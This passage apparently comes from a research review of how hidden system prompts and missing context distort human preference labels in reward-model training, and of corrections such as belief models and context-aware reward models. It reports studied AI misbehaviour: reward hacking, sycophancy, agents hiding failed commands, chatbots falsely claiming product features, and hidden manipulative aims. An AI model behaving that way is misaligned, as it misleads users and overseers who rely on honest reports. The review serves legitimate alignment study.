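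The reward model nevertheless learned to favour the word "AI". When it compared similar answers, it gave the one with the word a higher score 77% of the time. Further training with this reward model raised the share of the policy's answers that contained "AI" from 19% to 100%. DPO had the same effect.

Hahm and colleagues also tested more harmful habits, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's own survival. All became more common when the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. The word "AI" did not become more common when answers with and without it were equally good, but when answers with it were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised its frequency from 11% to 33%.

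The labels could also affect models that did not start with this habit. When Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models on the same preference data, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Several existing methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the main model's habit from spreading or also limited how much its answers improved.

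Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Hidden prompts might create such a link. Suppose an operator tells a chatbot to give thorough answers and mention the operator's brand. Of two answers, the one that follows these instructions more closely may be both more thorough and more promotional. A rater who wants a thorough answer would choose it, and a reward model that does not receive the system prompt could learn to favour mentions of the brand as well. The policy might then mention the brand to users of other products, whose operators never asked for it.

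## Showing raters the prompt and conditions

Developers can try to prevent mistaken labels by giving raters the missing facts or by choosing raters who already know them. In the pharmacist example, raters read and use the hidden prompt if they can see it, but real raters may do neither.

### Displaying the full prompt

A system prompt is easy to display because the developer already has the text, but it can be long, and an operator may not want outside raters to read it. An assistant's memory, like the records that Huang and colleagues gave their assistants, may contain a user's diagnoses or debts.

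A developer could protect privacy and save time by showing raters only the relevant facts, such as "the user is a pharmacist". Someone then has to decide which facts are relevant, and any they leave out stay hidden. Raters may be even less likely to think of an omitted fact, because a summary looks complete. Even the full prompt contains only what the model received, so raters still wouldn't know about a debt or an illness that the user never mentioned.

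Raters may also skip a prompt they are shown. Suppose a developer gives the prompt in the pharmacist example to both the raters and the reward model, but 60% of raters skip it. Those raters choose the leaflet answer over the detailed one, even for a pharmacist. The detailed answer then wins only 40% of these comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 below the leaflet answer even when the prompt identifies the user as a pharmacist. If only 30% of raters skip the prompt, the detailed answer scores 0.85 above the leaflet answer.

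Developers can check whether raters use the system prompt by showing them the same pair of answers under two prompts that call for different choices, such as one that says to tutor and one that says to give full solutions. A rater who chooses the same answer both times probably did not use the prompt. Putting the prompt behind a button, as Chang and colleagues did with their agents' documents, saves time but probably makes raters more likely to skip it.

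### Displaying what the model did

People who supervise AI agents often miss errors even when the evidence is on their screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to collect recipes and 10 of 12 to compare ticket prices.

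In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. A rater with the same record could make the same mistake by relying on the log instead of checking the result.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, a new interface based on these results helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

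Visible failures are much easier to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the automated checks fail but often missed those that passed, even though they felt confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

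Raters might also check less as they gain experience. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people beforehand, and one described examining an AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking instead of full review.

These results suggest that developers should do more than attach a log. In the CUDA example, software outside the agent's control could record every failed command and list the failures at the top of the rating page, so the agent could no longer hide an error by discarding the message. Omissions are harder to display, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that reviewers may also need to know what an agent searched for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened.

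Participants in both projects judged whether work was correct, and nobody used their judgments as preference labels. Raters comparing two records have twice as much to read, although a difference between the records might help them notice an error.

### Letting users rate their own conversations

The person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for, and asking them to rate the answers avoids showing private information to strangers. ChatGPT already does this occasionally by showing a user two answers and asking which is better. However, users usually can't see the operator's system prompt or everything the model did. A student who wants to finish their homework may mark down a hint for the same reason an uninformed rater would.

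Users also have no obligation to choose carefully, and a company cannot easily slip test questions with known answers into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users. The company takes one answer from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. A user's choices then follow this formula:

P(user prefers A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

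Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 0.74, an attentive user should choose A in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a careless one in about 25. An algorithm uses these totals to estimate each user's attentiveness, and the company trains on the most attentive users' labels.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users, whose attentive choices came from a reward model. In their four main tests, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Dropping them did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose each model equally often.

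The filter could also remove the labels that make users valuable as raters. In its main form, the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose a user has an unusual need that model B serves as well as model A does. Even with full attention, this user will choose each model half the time and look careless. Cai and Li recognise that one cannot separate attentiveness from preference using a person's choices alone. They suggest grouping similar users, but a company may not know which circumstances to group them by.

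### New errors in users' ratings

Users may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so some of this preference may be taste rather than a mistake about quality.

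Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that users can also penalise accuracy. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a user repeatedly argued for a different answer, this version was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without that instruction. Yet in two studies with 398 people, users rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. The emails they wrote with feedback from either version ended up about equally good.

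But more flattery did not always earn more approval. Two versions that Naveed and Fain told to be agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three preference datasets were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

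In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages real users would give a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers added this reward to the usual ones for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts raised the rate by 9.7% and lowered the score by 4%.

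The strongest version also began saying goodbye too soon, sometimes repeating "bye" when the user wanted to continue. The share of its responses containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to associate the goodbye with approval, although the user may have been reacting to the whole conversation. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them.

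A similar signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released the update. It began to withdraw it three days later. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much of the damage came from the ratings alone.

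Companies can also learn from users' follow-up messages, such as complaints or requests for clarification. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of these messages improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Waiting for the consequences

Even a user who knows their own needs may not know whether an answer has met them. A shopper can be pleased with a recommendation until the television arrives without the promised resolution. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore ask for the rating after the rater has seen the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the outcome, so no real purchase is needed.

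In the main test, a chatbot can see the prices and features of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then decides whether to buy, learns from the simulation whether the product meets their requirement, and rates the chatbot. A purchase that fails the requirement is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A suitable purchase is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gets 0.8.

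Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is not fully accurate, because the chatbot's answer does not influence it. A false claim about a television can raise the shopper's expectations without improving the simulated television. An inaccurate simulation will still produce some wrong labels, but it will not reward the chatbot for misleading the shopper.

The researchers trained small Llama models on preferences from a larger one that played the shopper. With immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The small models learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With ratings given in hindsight, both satisfaction and true value rose.

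Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
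| **Satisfaction before the outcome** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Satisfaction after the outcome** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True value of the decision** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse. This is direct evidence that a missing fact can distort the kind of rating developers use for training. However, each person rated one chatbot instead of choosing between two answers. A language model also supplied all the training labels, so the study does not show how well a chatbot trained on people's hindsight ratings would perform.

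Raters would still fail to notice some mistakes after the delay. People who bought nothing received no new information, so they would not penalize a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. A more complete simulation could show them what they had missed. Other consequences, such as the effects of medical or career advice, may take years to appear and depend on much besides the answer.

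Hindsight can also make labels worse when harm is rare. Suppose an agent can delete old files directly or make a backup first. Direct deletion saves a minute but destroys something important in 1 of 100 tasks. If each rater sees a single outcome and prefers the faster method whenever nothing goes wrong, direct deletion wins 99% of comparisons, however serious the loss is in the other 1%. A rater who considered the risk beforehand might have chosen the backup. Showing raters the possible outcomes and their probabilities would let them weigh the rare loss.

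### Telling people about hidden aims

The closest test of showing people a hidden prompt comes from research on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot had a hidden prompt to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. One group received no notice, and another saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third group saw the label, a statement that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, and the exact wording of this instruction from its prompt.

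In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make risky decisions. Half used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which displayed a notice after the chatbot's third reply and labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

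Both experiments measured how far people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale:

| What participants saw | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| **Political chatbot, no notice** | 12.6 points |
| **Political chatbot, AI label** | 13.1 points |
| **Political chatbot, AI label, aim and instructions** | 6.3 points |
| **Advice chatbot, no warnings** | 15.3 points |
| **Advice chatbot, DISARM** | 3.3 points |

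The AI label probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence, and DISARM's warnings reduced chatbot influence by 78%. These reductions are not directly comparable because the topics, chatbots and tactics differed. Each disclosure also combined several elements, so neither experiment shows whether the instructions or the explanations would work alone.

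The benefit of warnings depends on how well the chatbot's aim is hidden. When Smith and colleagues interviewed twelve people about an early version, the chatbot was often so overt that participants noticed the manipulation on their own and had less reason to read the warnings. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One interviewee felt the chatbot was pushing them but could not tell how until they saw the labels. Warnings may therefore help most when people notice something odd but cannot explain it.

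DISARM also had information that would not normally be available, because it took the tactics and aims from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify these from the text, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model barely agreed with either (a kappa of 0.11 at most, where 0 is chance). A developer who has the system prompt can show it to raters. But if training has made a model manipulative, there may be no instruction to show.

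### Distrust and its effect on labels

The warnings made people more critical of the chatbots. DISARM users rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 in the other group. They also considered its advice more biased and less accurate. In the political experiment, people who saw the instructions felt colder towards the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though they were not significantly angrier.

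By the end of the DISARM experiment, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. Everyone had learned about the manipulation by then, so being manipulated probably explains much of the decline.

This criticism was reasonable, since every chatbot in the two experiments had a hidden aim. But neither experiment warned participants falsely or unnecessarily about an honest chatbot. Participants would have resisted the chatbot whether they had become better at recognising manipulation or just distrusted everything, so the opinion shifts cannot distinguish between these explanations. The political chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and some people may have dismissed sound arguments because they knew its aim.

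A general warning could cause that kind of overcorrection in raters. Suppose 2% of chatbots have a hidden instruction to promote a brand. Those chatbots mention it in 43% of answers, and others mention it in 5%. After seeing one mention, a Bayesian rater who knows these rates puts the chance of a hidden instruction at 15%. If a vague warning makes the rater believe that 30% of chatbots have such an instruction, the same mention raises their estimate to 79%. They would then reject many honest recommendations. Showing them the actual prompt would let them see whether the chatbot has the instruction, without making them suspicious of every chatbot.

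The opinion shifts also do not predict preference labels, because a warning that lowers a rater's opinion of both answers may not change which one they prefer. With the homework assistant, a warning about hidden instructions might even lead raters to mark the hint down as manipulation, whereas seeing the tutoring instruction would show them why the hint was appropriate.

Researchers could test whether context helps raters by showing them the same pairs of responses with no context, a general warning, or the actual system prompt. The pairs should come from a mix of chatbots with harmful instructions, legitimate instructions, and none. If the general warning led raters to reject tutoring hints as often as hidden advertisements, it would make them more suspicious without helping them tell harmful behavior from legitimate behavior.

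## Correcting for raters' beliefs during training

A developer may already have thousands of labels from raters who never saw the system prompt, and collecting them again with the prompt visible could be expensive. Some corrections therefore keep the labels and change how the reward model learns from them. The developer can model what the raters believed, have the reward model score outputs within a stated context, or give less weight to labels that look mistaken.

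### Working back from a rating to a value

A rating depends on what an answer is worth and on what the rater believes about the user. In the pharmacist example, suppose a detailed dosage answer is worth a to a pharmacist and −b to anyone else, and the rater thinks the user is a pharmacist with probability p. Compared with a stock leaflet answer worth 0, the rater values the detailed answer at:

rating = p × a − (1 − p) × b

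The developer wants to know a and b. A Bayesian rater with p = 0.64 gives a rating of +0.28, so 0.64a − 0.36b = 0.28. This is one equation with two unknowns, so several pairs of values fit it. Both a and b could be 1. Or a could be about 0.44 and b could be 0, which would make the answer harmless. Or a could be 4 and b about 6.3, which would make the answer very dangerous in the wrong hands.

A naive rater with p = 0.10 rates the same answer at −0.80, which adds the equation 0.10a − 0.90b = −0.80. Only a = 1 and b = 1 satisfy both equations.

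The developer can use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate these ratings from how often each group chooses an answer in the preference labels. Raters who value the detailed answer at +0.28 choose it 57% of the time, and raters who value it at −0.80 choose it 31% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, standard training would combine their choices into a share of 44% and score the detailed answer 0.24 below the leaflet for every user. The corrected values favour the detailed answer whenever the hidden prompt identifies a pharmacist, although no rater saw that prompt.

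### Belief models and the ambiguity that remains

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, generalise this calculation. Their *belief model* has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the pharmacist example |
|---|---|---|
| **Features** | The aspects of behaviour that matter to the rater | Dosages for a pharmacist, and dosages for someone else |
| **Ontology** | How much of each feature is really present | 1 and 0 if the user is a pharmacist |
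| **Feature beliefs** | How much of each feature the rater expects, given what they saw | 0.64 and 0.36 for the Bayesian rater |
| **Valid rewards** | The values that the features could have | Any a and any −b |

The developer looks for feature values that reproduce the ratings when combined with the rater's beliefs, then applies those values to what really happened. Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean the set of changes in true value that would leave every rating the same. With only the Bayesian rater, for instance, raising a by 0.36 and b by 0.64 would make the detailed answer better for pharmacists and worse for everyone else, but the rating would still be +0.28.

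A belief model is *complete* if any change in the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves the true values the same. The ratings then determine the true values, even if the raters are wrong. For example, the naive rater's −0.80 is a poor guide to which answer to prefer, but it gives the developer a needed equation.

The same rater can sometimes supply both equations. When the leaflet answer also comes from the model, the Bayesian rater's belief falls from 64% to 27%, and their rating of the detailed answer falls from +0.28 to about −0.46. A naive rater's belief stays at 10% in both comparisons, so the developer would get the same equation twice. If every rater is naive in the same way, more labels only make that one equation more precise.

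Restricting which rewards are considered valid can also help. If the developer knows that the benefit to a pharmacist equals the harm to anyone else, a and b are the same number, and one rating is enough to determine it. But if the restriction is wrong, it would produce wrong values that still fit the ratings perfectly.

Lang and Forré also consider a vulnerability in computer code that the rater does not detect. If raters never suspect such a flaw, their ratings contain no information about how bad it is. If they recognise it in short programs but miss it in long ones, the developer could learn how bad it is from the ratings of the short programs. The developer could then apply the same penalty to the long programs, provided that something other than the rater detects the flaw there.

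### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

The correction depends on knowing what the raters believed. Suppose the developer confuses the two raters in the pharmacist example and assigns the 64% belief to the naive one. The equations still have an exact solution, but it makes the detailed answer worth −1.52 to pharmacists and +0.48 to everyone else. A model trained on these values would give dosages to the wrong people. If the developer instead assumes that both raters believed 64%, no values fit both ratings, and the developer could easily mistake the conflict for a difference in taste.

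A small mistake about a rater's belief distorts the calculated values less when the raters' beliefs are far apart. If the developer puts the Bayesian rater's belief at 61% instead of 64%, the calculated values are a = 1.11 and b = 1.01. But suppose the two raters really believed 10% and 15%, so that their ratings were −0.80 and −0.70. Putting the second belief at 12%, also a three-point error, gives a = 3.7 and b = 1.3. The values are further off because the ratings come from a narrow range of beliefs, and the developer has to extend the line through them to 0% and 100%.

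Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this in the 2024 paper that introduced the software installation examples. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of the error in the values depends on how well the raters' different beliefs separate the possible outcomes. The theorem does not guarantee this when ambiguity remains.

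Collecting more labels does not fix wrong assumptions about raters' beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learning system, not the rater, has to estimate hidden states. It separates the error in the learned reward by source, and finds that adding comparisons reduces the error from having too few of them but leaves the error from a faulty model of the hidden states.

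Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact belief model using what they call *covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the other allows. If the developer's model is complete and covers the rater's real one, any values that fit the ratings lead to the true values.

For example, the developer may not know whether raters distinguish nurses from other users. A model with separate values for pharmacists, nurses and everyone else covers the simpler model with values only for pharmacists and everyone else, because it can give nurses the same value as everyone else. But the third value is another unknown, so the developer needs ratings from raters with a wider variety of beliefs to make the model complete. Adding kinds of user also doesn't correct wrong probabilities. If a model wrongly sets the Bayesian rater's probability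 that the user is a pharmacist at 10%, it cannot reproduce that rater's ratings with the correct values.

### Where the beliefs could come from

A developer could try to infer both raters' beliefs and their values from the same labels. Dandekar and colleagues, whose own formula adds raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities, list earlier attempts to infer beliefs about how an environment works. One of these, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), aims to separate people's goals from their possibly mistaken beliefs. In the pharmacist example, however, each new rater adds one equation and one unknown belief. Two raters give two equations with four unknowns, and the unknowns will outnumber the equations however many raters are recruited, unless the developer assumes that some of them share a belief.

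A developer could get the missing numbers by asking raters what they believe. After each comparison, a rater could estimate the chance that the user is a health professional. But raters may report beliefs that differ from the ones that guided their choice, and the question may make them think about the user for the first time. A developer could limit this second problem by asking only some raters, or by asking only after they have submitted their label.

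Lang and Forré propose instead that a developer adapt a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic what a human evaluator believes after seeing the same evidence. The proposal depends on the model representing the things people care about, and on the adaptation reproducing people's mistakes. They present it as a preliminary idea and did not test it.

The only test among these proposals for raters who see too little is a small simulation by Lang and colleagues. They used their installation examples and gave the learning algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs:

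| Situation | Standard training | Training with the rater's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA, 50% chance of success, rater moderately suspicious** | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs with a normal log |
| **CUDA, 10% chance of success, rater very suspicious** | Installs with a normal log | Stops after the driver | Stops after the driver |
| **NumPy, rater trusts silence** | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
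| **NumPy, rater distrusts silence** | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Knowing the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these, the second CUDA case, to luck. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added code to hide errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward model can fit those choices perfectly while assigning a very high value to a success with hidden errors and a correspondingly low value to a normal one.

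The rater's choices in the NumPy example are enough to determine the values because the value of a whole task must equal the sum of its steps' values, which rules out the alternatives. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some values that fit the rater's choices lead to a worse policy than standard training does. A developer who corrects for beliefs without checking whether other values also fit the choices could therefore make the agent worse.

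### Judging within an explicit context

A developer usually has the system prompt even if the raters did not see it, so the developer can give it to the reward model. The method of Pitis and colleagues first tries to identify which context applies, then judges the outputs within it. Distributional preference learning instead estimates how widely an output's value varies.

They also show how errors in the two steps add up. Let D be the true difference in value between two outputs, averaged over the possible contexts, and let D̂ be the reward model's estimate of it. For each context z, D_z is the difference within that context and P(z) is its probability given the prompt. A hat again marks an estimate:

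|D − D̂| ≤ Σ P(z) × |D_z − D̂_z| + Σ |D̂_z| × |P(z) − P̂(z)|

The sum of P(z) × |D_z − D̂_z| measures mistakes in judging outputs when the context is known. The other sum measures mistakes in guessing the context, and gives more weight to contexts where the reward model's scores for the outputs differ greatly.

In the pharmacist example, the detailed answer is worth 1 more than the stock leaflet answer if the user is a pharmacist and 1 less otherwise, and the true average difference is +0.28. A reward model that scores answers perfectly within each context but puts the probability of a pharmacist at 10% instead of 64% estimates −0.80. Its error of 1.08 comes entirely from the wrong probabilities, which are off by 0.54 for each context (1 × 0.54 + 1 × 0.54 = 1.08). Giving the reward model the hidden prompt would remove that error, leaving only the accuracy of its scores within the context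 as a concern.

To test those judgments, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the better answer. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response with health facts is better if the user is a student completing a nutrition project, but the response about the food industry is better if the student is preparing for a business competition. Without the context, a reward model can do no better than chance. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the intended answer in 97% of the criterion examples and 95% of the scenario examples.

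The researchers then trained an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters on part of this data and some ordinary preference data. They tested it on new examples and on a separate dataset in which the context was a system prompt:

| Model, given the context | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model before this training** | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| **Reward model after this training** | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
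| **Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters)** | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The results for system prompts are the most relevant to hidden instructions, and also the lowest. The system prompts are a harder test of the trained model because its training examples came from the same process as the other two test sets. Pitis and colleagues also made their own examples easy to judge once the context was known, to avoid ambiguous labels.

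Reward models sometimes ignored the context. In another test, Pitis and colleagues took pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and instructed the models to give higher ratings to poor responses. A model that followed the instruction would rarely choose the response the user preferred. The trained reward model still chose it 51.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

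Missing context was also hard to guess in the Chatbot Arena data. The trained reward model predicted users' choices 77.2% of the time without any context. Accuracy rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, but reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen. The 90.9% figure overstates what a developer could achieve with new pairs, because the guessed context could reveal the user's choice. It still suggests that a reward model can use a suitable context when given one.

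Past choices can help developers infer missing context if that context stays the same. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses for each. The reward model matched 52.8% of these choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the full profile. An operator's system prompt may also stay the same across many conversations, but choices by raters who never saw it would reflect their own assumptions instead of the operator's instructions.

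For the same reason, a context-aware reward model needs some judgments from people or models who knew the context. Otherwise, it would learn to associate the uninformed raters' mistakes with the system prompt, as in the homework example.

### Finding the relevant part of a context

Later tests suggest that a reward model can have the right context and still use it badly. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models profiles of imaginary users based on real answers to the World Values Survey. A full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about their preferred writing style. The models then chose between two responses, such as a warm and a cold answer to a question about family.

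The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full profile but more than 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. Some of this gap exists because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it had just the relevant statements. But the models clearly had difficulty picking out what mattered from a long profile. When a user's values pointed to one response and style to the other, the models tended to follow style. A long system prompt could cause similar trouble if a single sentence in it determines which answer is better.

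Reward models can also use a record of a user's past choices without relying much on which responses the user preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave small reward models a list of a user's earlier comparisons, then reversed the labels so that every chosen response became the rejected one. The reversed list describes a user with opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed. The models had done far better in training with the list than without it, so they were using something in it, which may have been clues such as the questions the user had asked.

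The alternative method stores the comparisons in a small set of the model's parameters. Each past choice adjusts these parameters to raise the scores of responses similar to the chosen one and lower the scores of those similar to the rejected one. Reversing a label therefore reverses the adjustment, and reversing the labels changed 78% of the predictions. On one dataset, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53% to 75%. Gains on the other two datasets were smaller, and all the users were simulated.

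A reward model could also represent uncertainty about what past choices imply. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats example choices as evidence about a shared criterion and estimates a range of probabilities for the next preference instead of a single number. The range could show when a few choices aren't enough to identify the context, but the estimate still assumes the example choices reflect the right criterion.

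### Giving doubtful labels less influence

A developer who cannot reconstruct a rater's beliefs or context may still suspect that a particular label is wrong. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of such labels through the *rationality parameter*, β. It measures how reliably people choose the output with the higher score:

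P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of a − score of b)))

With β = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 0, the rater chooses at random and the label carries no information. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for an ideally trained policy.) Developers normally use the same β for every label, but Horter and colleagues calculate it separately for each one:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − B)))

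Here B is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of B at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as B rises. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 for a label with a B of 0.3 and 0.05 for one with a B of 0.5.

Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose the full homework solution because they miss the clue to the tutoring instruction, and 25 choose the hint. With β = 1 for every label, the solution's fitted score is 1.10 higher than the hint's. Reducing β to 0.5 for the 75 mistaken labels cuts this lead to 0.58, and reducing it to 0.2 puts the hint ahead by about 0.74. The hint moves ahead when β for the mistaken labels falls below one third, because they outnumber the correct labels three to one.

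But β never becomes negative, so a mistaken label always pushes the scores in the wrong direction, even if only weakly. If all 100 raters had chosen the solution, no positive value of β would give the hint the higher score. In the pharmacist example, uninformed raters are just as unanimous about the leaflet when both answers come from the model.

Distrusting all the labels equally doesn't help either. Setting β to 0.5 for every label doubles the solution's best-fitting lead from 1.10 to 2.20, because if raters are less reliable, it takes a larger difference in score to explain why 75% of them agreed. A developer has to know which labels are wrong, not just that raters lacked information.

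### Tests with simulated bias

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of biased reasoning. For each question, they created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often that model answered new questions correctly.

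The language model was right 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with adjusted values of β. With any fixed β from 0.1 to 1, or with random values, it was right only about 1.7% of the time. Low fixed values weaken both correct and mistaken labels, so their failure is consistent with the calculation above. When there were five biased labels for every correct one, the model trained with adjusted values was still right 53.5% of the time.

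In a smaller test, Horter and colleagues set β according to whether the question was likely to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer. Similarly, when prompts are hidden, a general warning that raters probably lacked context would help little unless it identified which labels were wrong.

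The method worked only where the judging model recognised the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with training with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias to correct cases where the judging model systematically confused the biased and unbiased answers.

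A missing system prompt is a harder problem than these questions. Someone who knows probability can find the error in a biased answer from the question alone. But without the tutoring instruction, nothing in the homework question shows that choosing the full solution was a mistake. The judge would need the system prompt, and a judge that can use it to spot wrong labels could often choose the better output itself. Lowering β still has an advantage over replacing the rater's label, because if the judge wrongly flags a correct label, that label is weakened instead of reversed.

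### Choosing a correction

The corrections need different information, and none has had a full test on raters who lacked a system prompt:

| Correction | What the developer must know | Evidence from real raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief model** | What raters believed about the hidden facts, with enough variation between beliefs | None; Lang and colleagues simulated a rater whose beliefs they knew exactly |
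| **Context-aware reward model** | The context, and some judgments by people or models who knew it | Partial; Pitis and colleagues added contexts to existing human labels afterwards |
| **Adjusted β** | Which labels are probably mistaken, with some correct labels among them | None; Horter and colleagues created the biased labels themselves |

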